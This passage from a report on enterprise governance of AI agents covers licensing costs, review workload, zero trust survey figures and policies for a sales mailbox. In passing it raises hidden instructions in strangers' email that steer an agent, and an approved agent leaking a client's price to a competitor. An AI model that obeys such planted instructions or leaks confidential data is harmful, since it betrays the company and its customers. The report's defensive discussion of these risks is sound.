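Microsoft now charges extra for rules that control agents' access. Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access*, part of a tracker of Microsoft's documentation, records that applying Conditional Access to agents through Entra Agent ID requires an Agent 365 license. Agent 365 went on sale in May 2026 at a list price of $15 per user per month. Rules based on risk levels also require the Entra ID P2 plan, which Microsoft sold separately for $9 per user per month in 2025 and includes in some larger packages. At those prices, the two would cost a sales department of 50 people $14,400 a year.

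Fifty agents would cost the department no more in licenses than five, but they would take up more staff time. If each agent changes enough to need a new two-hour review every month, five agents would take 120 hours a year and 50 would take 1,200, about two-thirds of one employee's working time. Answering ten approval prompts a day, at two minutes each, would add about 120 hours a year. A company that tries to save that time by approving more quickly faces approval fatigue.

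A company could also save money by using a cheaper model. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst, recommends that most companies use cheaper and less capable agents for now, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). That may be sensible for sorting internal documents. But the company should check how well the cheaper model resists hidden instructions before using it for an agent that reads strangers' email, since the tests described earlier found large gaps between models.

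### How much of an organization zero trust covers

All these estimates assume that the controls cover the systems the agent uses. In 2024 the research company Gartner reported that 63% of organizations had fully or partly adopted a zero trust strategy. In most of them, it covered half of their systems or less. 16% said it covered three-quarters or more, and 11% said it covered less than a tenth. Gartner ran the survey in late 2023, before most companies had agents, so it now mainly shows how slowly the device version of these controls spread.

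Newer surveys often measure plans rather than how many systems are covered today. In 2025 the security company Zscaler, which sells zero trust products, published a survey in which 81% of organizations intended to adopt zero trust within a year. Even a company's average coverage may not matter much for the sales agent. If the customer database is an older system the company hasn't converted, the agent's most sensitive requests get none of the checks, even if the company has converted everything else.

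### Banning agents, listing them or limiting them

Most large organizations seem to allow agents but limit them to simple work. Infosys, an IT services company that sells AI projects, worked with the advisory firm HfS Research to survey 500 enterprises and published the results in 2026. Business Standard reports that only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and 16% had deployed agents across the whole enterprise. Almost 60% said even their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks.

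Organizations that approve agents one by one do not always review them all. Gravitee, which sells software for controlling agents' connections, surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for a report published in early 2026. About 14% said that all their agents had gone into use with full security approval. Gravitee benefits if organizations believe they need help with agents, and its survey does not compare how much data leaked under different policies. The choice between policies therefore depends more on what each would do in a particular department than on these survey results.

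| Policy | How it would work for the sales mailbox | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The mail service refuses every agent | Salespeople paste customers' emails into private chatbots |
| Approved list | The mail service admits only the five regional agents | An approved agent quotes Harlow's price to a competitor |
| Limits | An agent may draft any reply but send only routine ones to addresses on file | A salesperson approves a bad draft, or the address on file is wrong |

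Banning agents makes most sense where a leak would be very damaging and an agent would save little time, such as in a mailbox that three lawyers use to negotiate the sale of the company. A ban would be harder to maintain for a sales mailbox that receives 200 emails a day, because salespeople have a strong reason to want an agent's help.

An approved list and limits work best together in that department. The list keeps out the manager's Dot, and the limits reduce the damage from the company's own agent. The company also has to make the approved agent good enough that people want to use it. If adding a new product to the agent's price list takes a week, some salespeople will go back to their private chatbots.

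A company can use its own records to check whether an approved agent has replaced unapproved ones. The mail service logs each request to connect an outside app, and network records may show how often work laptops open consumer AI sites. If both numbers fall after the company introduces the approved agent, it has probably replaced some unapproved use. If connection requests fall but visits to AI sites rise, employees may have switched from personal agents to copying and pasting text into those sites.
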